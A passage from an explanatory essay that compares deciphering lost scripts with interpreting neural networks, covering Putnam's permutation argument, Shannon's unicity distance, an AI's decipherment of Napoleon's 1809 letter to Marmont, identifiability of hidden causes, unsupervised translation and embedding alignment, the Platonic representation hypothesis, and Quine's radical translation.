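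### Privileged relations

The usual reply is that some interpretations are better than others for reasons other than which sentences they make true. Lewis (1984) gives the best-known version in *Putnam's Paradox* and credits it to G. H. Merrill. Most possible classes of things are jumbles. Lewis's example of a jumbled object is the sum of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A minority of things and classes follow real similarities and differences in nature, and these make better referents. Lewis treats this fit with nature as a matter of degree and weighs it against making the theory true.

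Putnam answered that any such proposal is just more theory. If someone says that words refer to whatever causes people to use them, "causes" is itself a word, and the shuffle can reinterpret it along with the rest. Lewis replied that this confuses a constraint with a description of it. An interpretation has to respect the actual causal links or natural divisions, not just make the sentence about them true. Lewis's reply seems right, and it probably defeats Putnam's argument as a claim about what words refer to.

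Lewis's constraint is less help to someone with an unread tablet. The scribe meant something definite, and the decipherer has to find out what. The constraint helps only to the extent that the decipherer already knows which divisions are natural, and even then it may not be enough. In the table above, "is in Egypt" and "is warmer than" are about as natural as the expressions they replace. Natural rivals are easy to find with three cities and two predicates, but they should be much harder to find with ten thousand names and hundreds of relations, since every relation would need a natural counterpart under the same shuffle. Putnam's argument gives no reason to think that many rivals would meet that condition.

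Bueno and Meier answer Newman's objection differently, using what Rudolf Carnap called founded relations, which are physical relations that people can experience. These relations serve as an anchor, so a structure built from them is no longer trivial to find. Bueno and Meier admit that this means giving up pure structuralism.

### The dictionary

Stevan Harnad gives a version that needs less formal logic in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each unfamiliar word is defined by other unfamiliar words, so the search goes in circles without reaching a meaning.

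Harnad thought this would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language, and impossible for someone learning a first language. Decipherers and codebreakers seem to manage something close to the difficult version, he explained, because "their efforts are grounded in a first language and in real world experience". That agrees with what happened at Knossos, where the decipherers recognised horses, wheels and sums because they already knew what these were.

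The circle is also easy to break. Someone who knows what "horse", "young" and "female" mean can work out "foal" as a young horse, "mare" as a female horse and "filly" as a young female horse. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) makes the general point that the regress ends once enough of the defining words have meanings from elsewhere, and that the number needed depends on the dictionary's graph of definitions. An Alignment Forum post, *syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*, gives the similar example of a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, which is nearly useless alone but would become fully readable with a short bilingual text. A few known meanings can therefore reveal many others, provided there is a lot of internal structure connecting them.

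Harnad's argument is weaker than Putnam's in one respect, because it is an analogy rather than a proof. It shows that looking up definitions one after another won't produce meanings, but it doesn't rule out a cleverer procedure, such as comparing the whole pattern of definitions with the pattern in a language the learner already knows. His remark about codebreakers suggests that he would, rightly, count that as outside help.

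### How much text a cipher needs

Philosophers who say that the evidence leaves several readings open rarely say how many. In 1949, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out a way to count them for ciphers.

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another letter throughout the message. The English alphabet allows 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, so the uncertainty about the key is *H*(*K*) = log₂(26!) ≈ 88.4 bits. A codebreaker narrows down the possible keys using the redundancy of English. If all strings of letters were equally likely, each letter would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. In real English, a letter carries about 1.5 bits, because the letters before it make it partly predictable. The redundancy, *D*, is the difference, about 3.2 bits per letter.

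This means that only about one in 2^(3.2*N*) strings of *N* letters makes sense in English. Shannon's approximation treats each wrong key as if it turned the message into a random string, so the expected number of wrong keys that still produce sensible English is

2^*H*(*K*) × 2^(−*ND*) = 2^(*H*(*K*) − *ND*).

With ten letters, this comes to about 10¹⁷ wrong keys. With twenty letters it is about 22 million, and with forty it is around one in a trillion. The crossover, where the expected number falls to about one, is the unicity distance:

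*U* = *H*(*K*) / *D* ≈ 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters.

A message much shorter than this has no unique solution. For example, the ciphertext XYZ could stand for CAT or DOG. The Zodiac Killer, who murdered at least five people in California in the late 1960s, sent a newspaper a 13-character cipher that supposedly contained his name. This cipher is also too short to have a unique solution. Oranchak, Blake and Van Eycke (2024) note in *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* that people have proposed many thousands of solutions to it and that these generally can't be tested.

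Recent work suggests that the formula overestimates how much text is needed. Lin, in *Revisiting Unicity Distance*, imagined a codebreaker who knows that a message comes from one of six English novels, including *Moby Dick* and *Frankenstein*, but doesn't know which passage it is. A substitution cipher hides the letters but preserves the pattern of repetitions, so EYE and DID have the same pattern, while TOO has a different one. The codebreaker can therefore identify a passage if no other passage has the same pattern. Lin checked all 2,772,123 distinct passages of 18 letters and found that 99.2% had a unique pattern, although 18 letters is ten fewer than the formula suggests are needed.

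Most of the difference arises because a reader needs only the message, but the formula counts keys separately even when they produce the same message. ATTACKATDAWN contains seven different letters, so only about 31.6 of the key's 88.4 bits affect the result. An 18-letter message leaves at least eight letters of the alphabet unused, so at least 8! = 40,320 keys decode it identically. The short list of novels explains less of the difference, since the estimate fell only to about 25 letters when Lin put the smaller number of possible messages into the formula. Random strings generated from ordinary English letter frequencies also passed 99% at 18 letters, although even the best of these models underestimated the remaining ambiguity by about half.

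So a decipherer may need less text than Shannon's formula implies. But Lin's codebreaker has a complete list of the possible messages, which Shannon's does not.

### Napoleon's letter to Marmont

In March 1809, with Austria about to attack, Napoleon ordered a coded letter sent to General Marmont, whose troops were cut off in Dalmatia. It gave the positions of the French and allied armies. The key was lost, and the letter remained on the standard list of unsolved ciphers until September 2026. *Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809* (Church, 2026) describes how OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra deciphered the letter in about six hours from one low-resolution scan. Church, an engineer at the security firm SentinelOne, had never broken a cipher before.

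The letter has 1,300 units written with 155 different signs. It is a homophonic cipher, in which a common letter of the alphabet has several signs so that counting won't reveal it. The program first transcribed the signs and grouped marks that were the same sign in slightly different handwriting. Then it tried values for the unknown signs, scoring each attempt by how well its sequences of three, four and five letters matched French text by Hugo, Dumas and Marmont himself. Some signs kept spoiling otherwise good French, and 29 of them turned out to stand for whole words, such as *de*, *que* and *général*.

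Shannon's formula gives a rough idea of why this worked. If each of the 155 signs could stand for any of 26 letters, the key would contain about 729 bits. If French is about as redundant as English, about 230 signs of text would be enough to determine the key. Allowing each sign a thousand possible values, to include whole words, raises that to about 480, still far below 1,300. These figures support Church's statement in Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* that there was "essentially zero chance" of a wrong key producing coherent and historically consistent text. But they apply to the letter as a whole, and five signs remain ambiguous because each occurs only once, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026).

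Besides knowing that the language was French, the program took as given 33 letter values from a partial key that the historian Daniel Tant had already compiled. These values covered 435 of the 1,300 units. On the rough figures above, French alone should have been enough to single out the solution. But the formula counts solutions without measuring how hard they are to find, so the search might not have found the solution without the key.

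The Marmont letter is one of many. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who maintains the list, told AFP that AI had cracked most of the ciphers on it since mid-September (*'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, The Straits Times, 2026). He expects some of the rest to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help solve them. These successes have greatly reduced the labour of solving a cipher in a known language, but they give little reason to expect the same for an unknown language.

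### When the language is also free

*D* is the part of the formula that depends on a known language. To use it, the codebreaker must be able to tell English from nonsense, or at least score one string as more English than another.

A codebreaker who doesn't know which language a message is in needs only a little more text to decipher it, provided the language is on a known list. Suppose the list has 7,000 languages, all with the same alphabet and about the same redundancy, and the codebreaker has good statistics for each. Not knowing the language adds log₂ 7,000 ≈ 12.8 bits of uncertainty, which takes about four more letters of text to resolve. Ventris was in roughly this position without knowing it, because Linear B recorded a language that scholars could already read.

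If the language isn't among the known candidates, even a long text doesn't guarantee a unique decipherment. Decoding a long English message with the wrong substitution key produces text that looks like gibberish but would be valid in a language that is like English with its letters swapped. That language has the same redundancy, number of common words and grammar as English. Someone who has never seen English has no reason to prefer English to that language, so all 26! keys remain possible however long the message is.

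The codebreaker in this position can measure the language's redundancy, *D*, fairly accurately from the message, because swapping letters leaves the amount of repetition unchanged, but still has no way to use it. This is the same problem as Putnam's shuffle, with letters instead of cities.

In practice, every decipherer knows something about human languages in general. A linguist could reject many of the swapped languages as unpronounceable because they would contain words made entirely of consonants. Ventris used knowledge of this kind when he identified the vowels from their positions in words. But this knowledge comes from outside the text. Shannon's argument proves, under an idealised model of ciphers, that enough text singles out a key when the language is known. When the language is unknown, this usual reason for trusting a decipherment no longer applies, though the argument doesn't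 prove that such text can never be read.

The same arithmetic helps explain why loose decipherments fail. If a decipherer may read each letter in either of two ways, with a new choice each time it occurs, the number of possible readings doubles with every letter. In effect, *D* falls from 3.2 bits to 2.2, and the text needed rises from 28 letters to 40. With about nine choices per letter, *D* falls to zero and no amount of text is enough. Robert Graysmith's 1986 solution to the Zodiac Killer's longer cipher had this fault because he rearranged the letters to make words. Oranchak and his co-authors recount that the FBI concluded that "the solution has been forced" and that almost any words could be made to look as logical.

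### Rotating hidden causes

Because a network's activations are continuous quantities, there are many more ways to scramble them than to scramble letters, which are separate symbols. Statisticians faced this problem when inferring hidden causes from measurements, long before anyone tried to interpret a neural network.

Suppose that pupils' exam results depend on two hidden abilities, numerical (*n*) and verbal (*v*). The two are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution, the usual bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores, measured from the class average, are

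maths = 2*n* + *v*
language = *n* + 2*v*

Each score has a variance of 2² + 1² = 5, and their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together, is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4.

A second statistician thinks that the real causes are general ability (*g*) and a leaning towards numbers over words (*t*). These are the original causes rotated by 45 degrees:

*g* = (*n* + *v*)/√2
*t* = (*n* − *v*)/√2

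Rewriting the scores in these terms gives

maths = (3*g* + *t*)/√2
language = (3*g* − *t*)/√2

The variance of each score is now (9 + 1)/2 = 5, and the covariance is (9 − 1)/2 = 4, as before. The new causes are also independent, and each is Gaussian with a variance of 1. A joint Gaussian distribution is determined by its means, variances and covariances, so the two accounts predict the same distribution of exam results for every possible class, and testing more pupils would not distinguish them.

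Plotted against each other, two independent Gaussian causes with equal variances form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. Any other rotation would work as well as 45 degrees, so there are infinitely many equally good accounts. These accounts differ in the causes themselves, not just in their names, since "numerical ability" and "general ability" are different things. An analyst who picks the wrong rotation therefore identifies the wrong causes.

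This matters for networks because the formula given earlier for activations, a weighted sum of fixed directions, has the same form. If the concepts' strengths were independent Gaussians, no one could tell from the activations alone which directions were correct.

### Causes that aren't Gaussian

Other distributions can help distinguish the two accounts. Suppose that *n* and *v* are independent and each is spread evenly between the same two limits. The cloud is then a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns it into a diamond. The new causes are not independent, because *t* has to be zero when *g* is at its maximum. Someone who assumes that the real causes are independent can therefore reject the rotated account.

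Sparse causes, which are zero most of the time, are even easier to recover. If there are two causes and usually only one is active at a time, most of the points lie along two lines, one in the direction of each cause. Sparse autoencoders rely on a similar assumption, but they usually learn more features than there are dimensions, which requires further conditions.

Pierre Comon published the standard result for the simple case in 1994. If the measurements are a reversible linear mixture of independent causes, and at most one of the causes is Gaussian, the causes are identifiable except for their order and scale. Order and scale remain undetermined because the data stay the same when someone swaps the names of *n* and *v*, doubles a cause and halves its weights, or reverses the sign of both a cause and its weights. Even on a fixed scale, three causes can be ordered and signed in 3! × 2³ =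 48 ways.

Linear mixtures are a special case. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues published a theorem about disentanglement, the attempt to train a network so that each number in its internal summary of an image tracks one underlying factor, such as an object's colour, size or position. They showed that two or more independent hidden causes can be mixed in infinitely many ways into new variables with exactly the same distribution, even though each new variable depends on every old one. If the function that turns causes into images is unrestricted, it can undo the mixing and produce the same images.

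Their proof stretches each cause until its distribution is Gaussian, applies the rotation above, and then undoes the stretching. This works for almost any starting distribution, so non-Gaussian causes don't help when the mixing function is unrestricted. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had made much the same point about nonlinear mixtures in 1999, but many deep learning researchers still hoped that the right training method would find the factors by itself.

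Locatello's group also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. The random starting point and the training settings often mattered more than the choice of method, and the group found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. These experiments are better evidence about the methods of the time than the theorem is, since the theorem allows a particular method to favour the right answer. It shows only that any such preference has to come from the method or from further assumptions, not from the data.

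Later work mostly asked which further assumptions would be enough. In 2020 Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues showed that a second observed quantity, such as time or a class label, can make the causes identifiable if it changes their distributions in enough different ways. The same year, Locatello and others got a similar result using pairs of images that shared some causes, without labels for which ones were shared. In 2021 Daniella Horan, Eitan Richardson and Yair Weiss identified the causes without extra data by assuming that they are not Gaussian and that the mixing function preserves small distances. These results make the 2019 theorem look less like a general prohibition, since it applies only when the analyst assumes nothing about how the causes produce the data, but none of them provides a way to name the recovered causes.

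Ventris's grid was also correct only up to relabelling, but its signs shared rows and columns, so a few place names were enough to decipher the script. When causes are independent, an analyst who knows that one is colour learns almost nothing about which of the others is size, and each may need its own outside evidence. But words and concepts are far from independent, and researchers have used the relations among words to translate between languages without paired texts.

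## The view that rich structure can fix meaning

Putnam's shuffled cities gave an incorrect interpretation that still made sense. On a more optimistic view of decipherment, a language with enough words and connections among them has no such rival interpretations. If so, someone could understand a long enough text without a bilingual text or a single known name. Researchers who hope to translate the calls of sperm whales have developed this view the furthest.

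### Choosing the most plausible translation

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues (2022) consider someone who knows English well and has many texts in an unknown language, such as that of whales, but has nothing that links the two. They define a correct translation as the one an imaginary mermaid who speaks both languages would give, and they measure a translator's error by how often its translations differ from hers.

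Since nobody can consult the mermaid, the method chooses among translators using a prior, which is a score for how plausible each English text is as a translation. A language model can supply one. GPT-3, for example, gave a sentence about a calf nursing from its mother more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence about its father. The method runs every candidate translator on the whole collection of texts and keeps the one whose output is most plausible.

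A mistranslation can seem plausible at first. Suppose a translator renders the whales' word for "reef" as "ocean basin". A sentence about a whale that has just returned from the ocean basin sounds reasonable. But the next paragraph mentions many sea turtles at the basin, and turtles don't live that deep. GPT-3 assigned this passage a probability about a thousand times lower than that of the correct version. The translator could change the turtles into something else, but then other sentences about turtles would stop making sense.

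### Three Welsh sentences

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the idea with an English speaker who knows no Welsh. The speaker knows that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea, which are tiny shrimp-like animals. Three of these facts also appear in Welsh, but the speaker doesn't know which three:

- *bwytaodd siarc siarc*
- *bwytaodd eog bennog*
- *bwytaodd siarc eog*

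*Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence and "eat" is in every English one, so they probably match. *Siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, and "sharks" is the only English word that does. The only other animal word that occurs with *siarc* is *eog*, and the only other one that occurs with "sharks" is "salmon". The remaining Welsh word, *bennog*, occurs with *eog*, and the remaining English animal word, "herring", occurs with "salmon".

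The speaker can also work out the word order from the sentences. In *bwytaodd siarc eog*, either animal could be eating the other. But the speaker knows of nothing that eats sharks except other sharks, and so infers that the shark is eating the salmon and that Welsh puts the verb first and the eater second. This is roughly right, although *bwytaodd* means "ate". The inference didn't depend on the likeness between *siarc* and "shark", so invented words would have worked just as well.

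There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to match the three Welsh animals with the four English ones, and only one of them turns every Welsh sentence into a known fact. Without the sentence about cannibal sharks, two of them would. *Siarc*, *eog* and *bennog* could then be shark, salmon and herring, or they could be salmon, herring and mysidacea.

Putnam would answer this by changing the meaning of "eat" along with the names of the fish. The English speaker can't do that, because the test is whether the translations agree with what English speakers believe about eating. So the theory doesn't refute Putnam, because it adds a translator who already knows what eats what.

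### How much common ground a translator needs

The general version treats each language as a graph, with a node for each thing and an arrow for each fact about two things. Unlike the English speaker in the example, the translator doesn't need the two languages to agree perfectly. For each possible fact, the source language copies English with probability α. Otherwise, a fresh random draw determines whether the fact holds.

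| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | Share of source sentences that the chosen translator gets wrong |
| *n* | Number of things in the English graph |
| *r* | Number of things in the source graph, each matching an unknown one of the *n* |
| *d* | Average number of arrows leaving each thing in the English graph |
| α | Common ground, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete agreement) |
| *m* | Number of source sentences in the collection |

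With at least 99% probability, the most plausible translator satisfies

err ≤ O( log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) √(*r* log *n* / *m*) ),

where O(…) means "at most some fixed multiple of".

The square-root term comes from the shortage of text and shrinks towards zero as *m* grows, although halving it takes four times as many sentences. The other term, log *n* / (α²*d*), doesn't contain *m*, so it remains even with unlimited text. Once the translator has seen every fact in the source language, more sentences only repeat those facts, so two matchings that fit them equally well will both still fit. In the Welsh example, a thousand more copies of the two sentences without the cannibal shark would still leave two readings.

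Multiplying the top and bottom of that term by *r* gives *r* log *n* / (α²*dr*), which resembles Shannon's formula. The top is roughly the logarithm of the number of possible matchings, like the uncertainty about a cipher's key. The bottom is the number of facts available to rule matchings out, discounted for disagreement between the languages. Ambiguity therefore becomes rarer as each thing takes part in more facts. (The formal theorem counts arrows in the source graph instead, which makes a difference when the source language covers only part of the English graph.)

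Correct translations become harder to tell from wrong ones as the common ground, α, shrinks. Suppose one in ten possible facts holds. If α is 0.5, a correctly translated sentence is a known English fact 55% of the time, against 10% for a wrongly translated one. If α is 0.1, the figures are 19% and 10%. At zero they are both 10%, and no method can do better than guessing, because the source facts carry no information about the English ones. As α approaches zero, both terms of the bound grow without limit. The ambiguity term grows faster, since with a tenth of the common ground, each thing needs a hundred times as many connections to keep that term the same.

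With its actual constants, the theorem guarantees nothing if α is 0.5, one in ten possible facts holds, and both languages have 10,000 things, because the ambiguity term in the formal version is well above 1. With 100,000 things, each connected to about 10,000 others, it allows an error of 36%. These constants are probably loose. In experiments on artificial languages with up to nine source nodes, ten target nodes and about five arrows per node, Goldwasser and colleagues found that the translator was more accurate with more sentences, more common ground and more nodes in the source language.

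The theorem's use of random graphs may also make the method look more effective than it is. Two nodes in a random graph rarely have the same connections, but real languages have many words whose connections are nearly the same. "Herring" and "sprat" are an example, since the two fish have much the same prey and predators.

A second theorem drops the assumption that sentences are built from parts and assumes only that a random fraction α of all texts is nonsense in both languages, as "I died 3 times tomorrow" presumably would be to a whale. The error is then at most of order log |Θ| / (α min(*m*, |*T*|)), where |Θ| is the number of candidate translators and |*T*| is the number of texts that the source language allows. For this bound to be small, the translator has to be simple compared with the language. Experiments with 100,000 artificial texts agreed with this result too.

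Both theorems show that the most plausible translator is probably close to correct, but they don't show that anyone could find it in a reasonable time. They also assume that the correct translator is among the candidates. Nobody has yet used the method to translate whale communication.

### Lost languages and unpaired texts

Programs had already matched real languages without parallel texts, though with much more help than the theory requires. Snyder, Barzilay and Knight (2010), in *A Statistical Model for Lost Language Decipherment*, gave a program Ugaritic words and a separate collection of Hebrew. They report that it matched 29 of the 30 Ugaritic letters to their Hebrew counterparts and found the right Hebrew relative for 60% of the Ugaritic words that have one. Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019), in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, did the same for Linear B and Greek, and their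 program correctly translated 67.3% of the Linear B words with Greek relatives.

These results are impressive, but the researchers had told each program which language to compare with the script. Most of the experts Ventris consulted about Linear B had been wrong about which language it recorded.

Luo, Hartmann and colleagues (2020) tried to do without this information in *Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior*. Their program used general facts about how languages change, such as that a *k* is unlikely to turn into an *m*, and could work on texts without spaces between words. They tested it on Gothic, which scholars can read, and counted an answer as correct if the right match was among the program's ten best guesses.

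The program succeeded 82% of the time when the known language was Proto-Germanic, the reconstructed ancestor of Gothic, but 21% of the time with Old Norse, a more distant relative, and 5% with Old English. In these tests, the Gothic text had no word spaces and the program had no prior knowledge of Gothic's sounds. Word spaces and knowledge of the sounds both narrowed the gap between the known languages. Luo and colleagues concluded that a closely related known language is "vital for decipherment".

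They then tested the program on Iberian, an undeciphered language of ancient Spain. It correctly matched up to 75% of the personal names that Roman scribes had also recorded in Latin, but those names are anchors. When it compared Iberian with whole languages to look for a relative, none was clearly the closest. Basque, which many earlier theories favoured, stood out a little, but Luo and colleagues suggest that this may only reflect a similar sound system and a few similar number words. The lack of a clear match fits the current view among specialists that Iberian has no known living relative, and it means the program found no good reference system for translating Iberian.

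Modern languages offer far more text, which makes a different method possible. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a word or a longer text, so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that word embeddings are arranged similarly in different languages, and used a short bilingual word list to map one language's arrangement onto another's. By 2017 Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and others could do this without a word list.

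In the exam example, no one could recover the original causes because a round Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle. Word embeddings form clusters, such as countries, foods and numbers, and usually only one rotation lines these up with the clusters of another language. But finding that rotation requires good embeddings, which take a lot of text to learn. Luo and colleagues point out that scholars have at most a few thousand words for most ancient languages.

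### Translating between the embeddings of two models

Neural networks can produce as much text, or at least as many embeddings, as anyone wants. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) imagine an attacker who steals a database of embeddings without the documents behind them. The attacker doesn't know which model produced the embeddings and can't run it, but does know that the documents are in English and has another embedding model to use as a reference.

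Their method, vec2vec, trains a translator between the two models' embeddings, using different texts for each model. For each model, one small network maps its embeddings into a shared space, and another maps from the shared space into that model's embedding space. During training, another network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator learns to produce embeddings that this network classifies as genuine.

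Matching the overall shape of the cloud wouldn't be enough, because a translator could do that while sending emails about trading to the place for recipes. So the training also penalises the translator if an embedding changes when it goes to the other model's space and back, or into the shared space and back. It also penalises changes in how similar two texts are to each other. When Jha and colleagues removed either the round-trip penalty or the similarity penalty, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91% to zero.

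The researchers tested vec2vec by having it translate an embedding from one model, then checking whether the closest of the other model's embeddings belonged to the same text. Three of the five main models were built on the same network, BERT, and their embeddings mostly matched without any translation. The pairs built on different networks are the informative ones, because comparing their raw embeddings did no better than chance. Each range below covers several pairs of models.

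| Texts and models | Candidates | Correct match ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, like the training data | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Questions and answers, with CLIP (trained on both images and text) as one of the models | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The top row is strong evidence that relations alone can determine a very detailed matching. The method also recovered some meaning. Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron, then turned them back into text. For some pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that 80% of the results revealed something about the original email. This standard is lenient, since one email listing trades came out as a vague remark about future transactions.

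Training was also unreliable. With unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, and the main results come from the best of several runs. An attacker with no paired texts could not directly check which run had worked.

### A rotation is enough

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced most of this machinery with a search for a rotation. It sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and makes a table for each model of how similar its clusters are to one another. It then searches for the pairing of clusters between the models that makes the two tables match.

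Suppose there were only three clusters in each space:

| Model A | Similarity | Model B | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters 1 and 2 | 0.6 | Clusters X and Z | 0.6 |
| Clusters 1 and 3 | 0.3 | Clusters Y and Z | 0.3 |
| Clusters 2 and 3 | 0.1 | Clusters X and Y | 0.1 |

Cluster 1 is in the pairs with similarities 0.6 and 0.3, and so is Z, so they match. Likewise, 2 matches X and 3 matches Y. The program can do this without information about a cluster's topic, such as football. But if all three similarities were equal, any matching would fit, as with the ambiguous fish.

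The program repeats this 30 times with different clusters, because any single attempt may go wrong. It uses the matched clusters as landmarks to roughly pair individual embeddings, finds the rotation that best fits those pairs, and then improves the pairs and the rotation in turn. With 60,000 texts, it ranked the correct match first at least 96% of the time for every pair of models. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. For one pair of models, it sometimes reached a worse solution that was still right about 90% of the time.

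This success makes it much less likely that vec2vec worked because of some peculiarity of its training, but it doesn't show that the two models had learned the same things independently. The models in these tests were trained on large collections of human text, and the embeddings to be matched came from different parts of one data set, so both sets probably covered the same topics in similar proportions.

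### Pictures and captions

Matching a vision model to a language model is a harder test, because the two learn from different kinds of data. In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) extended the cluster method to 21 such pairs. They measured the share of candidates that ranked ahead of the right one, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On a standard set of captioned photographs, with the links between photographs and captions removed, the average was 0.154, or about 154 captions in every 1,000.

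That is much better than chance but far from a translation. A CLIP model trained on 400 million captioned images scored 0.0006. The unpaired method mostly found broad categories, such as the type of scene. It sorted small photographs into ten classes with 47% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. When the photographs and captions came from different data sets, the average score worsened to 0.236.

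Schnaus and colleagues also retested vec2vec on text. They averaged over runs instead of choosing the best one, and got 0.41, which is close to chance. Dar's method scored 0.0003, and Schnaus and colleagues' own method was nearly perfect. So the problem with text was the older method, whereas with images and captions it seems to be mostly the embeddings.

They found that unpaired matching works well when the two spaces have similar geometry. In tests across seven scientific domains, a standard measure of that similarity explained 69% of the variation in success, but calculating it requires matching samples. Schnaus and colleagues admit that nobody can yet tell reliably from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough to align. The same problem with checking made Type III texts so hard to decipher.

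### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed an explanation for why separately trained networks have similar geometry. Their Platonic representation hypothesis says that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. On this account, photographs and sentences are different views of the same world, and a good enough model of either will end up representing that world.

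Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images. For each image, they found its ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a language model, then counted how many the two lists shared. The overlap increased as the language models improved.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with more candidates. The average overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates, or between one and two neighbours out of ten, to 0.008 with 15 million. With few candidates, both models may pick the same neighbour for a car simply because it is the only other car. With millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. The overlap is still above chance, and a finer test is naturally harder. But the neighbours found by two vision models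 continued to overlap under the same conditions, so the size of the collection can't be the whole explanation.

They also found that the gains from better language models levelled off with recent ones. According to them, vision and language models divide the world into the same main categories but organise the details within each category differently.

As a null control, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images. Some measures still showed similarity, and more of it for larger networks. Wider networks have more numbers that can line up by chance, and deeper ones have more layers to search for the best match. When the researchers corrected for these effects, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall geometric similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45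 on one common measure. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. So the networks' representations increasingly matched in which items are near each other, but not in how far apart the items are.

Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues think even this claim may be too strong, because with only 1,024 images the "nearest" neighbours are often not very near. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proposes a different compromise, that networks come to share a structure of relations but not a geometry. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), four studies of the hypothesis reached conflicting conclusions about the same models because they used different criteria.

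Part of the dispute is therefore about what "the same representation" means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters say which transformations they allow when comparing two networks. If they allow almost any linear map, nearly any two networks will seem to have converged on a small sample, but if they require identical distances, networks of different sizes will generally fail to match. The permissive version has the fault that Newman found in Russell, because a structure that can be found anywhere is uninformative. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that the hypothesis has no criterion for what a representation is about, so chance correlations could be mistaken for a shared reality.

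The objection that such a mapping is trivial mostly doesn't apply to the rotation between text models, because the rotation preserves distances and correctly matched thousands of texts that the program had not used to find it. Between vision and language models, the evidence supports only coarse agreement. The full Platonic hypothesis goes well beyond this, and unpaired matching can work even if the hypothesis is false.

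### A known language after all

All these successes rely on a reference system that someone already understands. The programs used Hebrew to decipher Ugaritic and Greek to decipher Linear B. The attacker with the stolen embeddings has a model that can embed any English sentence, and the whale researchers would have English. This looks like Gelb's Type I, an unknown writing in a known language.

One can align two embedding spaces without understanding either, but the result is a dictionary between two unknown languages. Scholars would be in a similar position if Davis were right that the Phaistos Disk and Linear A record the same language.

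I think this objection is correct in that the theory does not overturn Gelb's verdict on an isolated text. But the theory does change what counts as isolated. Gelb's decipherers looked for a known language related to the unknown one, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues need only a language whose speakers know some of the same facts. Their theory also partly answers the problem of English with its letters swapped. If the messages describe a familiar world at great length, the codebreaker might work out which words mean "shark" and "salmon" without ever learning how to pronounce them.

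Supporters of this view can make a stronger argument about neural networks. A network trained on human text or photographs has learned from the world people live in, and people already have other models of that world that they can query and partly understand. If this shared world gives the networks enough in common, a reference system would be available for any network trained on human data, and no such network would be a true double unknown.

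This reply is convincing for embeddings of ordinary text, but it is weaker for individual features inside a network, because a rotation that matches whole texts doesn't show what each feature does. It also depends on the common ground including the particular thing a researcher wants to understand. Dar's program pairs every cluster with one in the other space, even when there is no good match, so a concept that people lack could get the label of the nearest human concept.

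A network trained on something else would be harder still to decipher. Someone who found the undocumented electronic-nose network wouldn't know which reference system to try, and would have to test one after another, as Luo and colleagues did with Iberian.

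## The view that a neural network always comes with anchors

People who study a language model usually have documentation for it and know which languages its training text was in. They can also type in any sentence and read the output. This suggests a third view, that they are less like decipherers than like field linguists, who learn an unknown language by spending time with its speakers. If every network comes with outside information, none is isolated in Gelb's sense, and his verdict may be true but not apply to networks.

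### Questioning a speaker

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined an extreme version of the field linguist's task, which he called radical translation. A linguist arrives among people whose language nobody else speaks, with no interpreter and no related language. When a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" as a guess, waits for another rabbit, says "Gavagai?" and watches the response.

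The linguist also has to guess which responses mean yes and no. If the guess is wrong, later results will stop making sense and the linguist will have to start again. Quine (1987), in *Indeterminacy of Translation Again*, compared the ability to ask questions with the advantage physics has over astronomy, since physicists can run experiments and astronomers mostly have to watch. In this comparison, decipherers are like astronomers, because Ventris, for example, could not write a new tablet and ask a scribe at Knossos whether it made sense.

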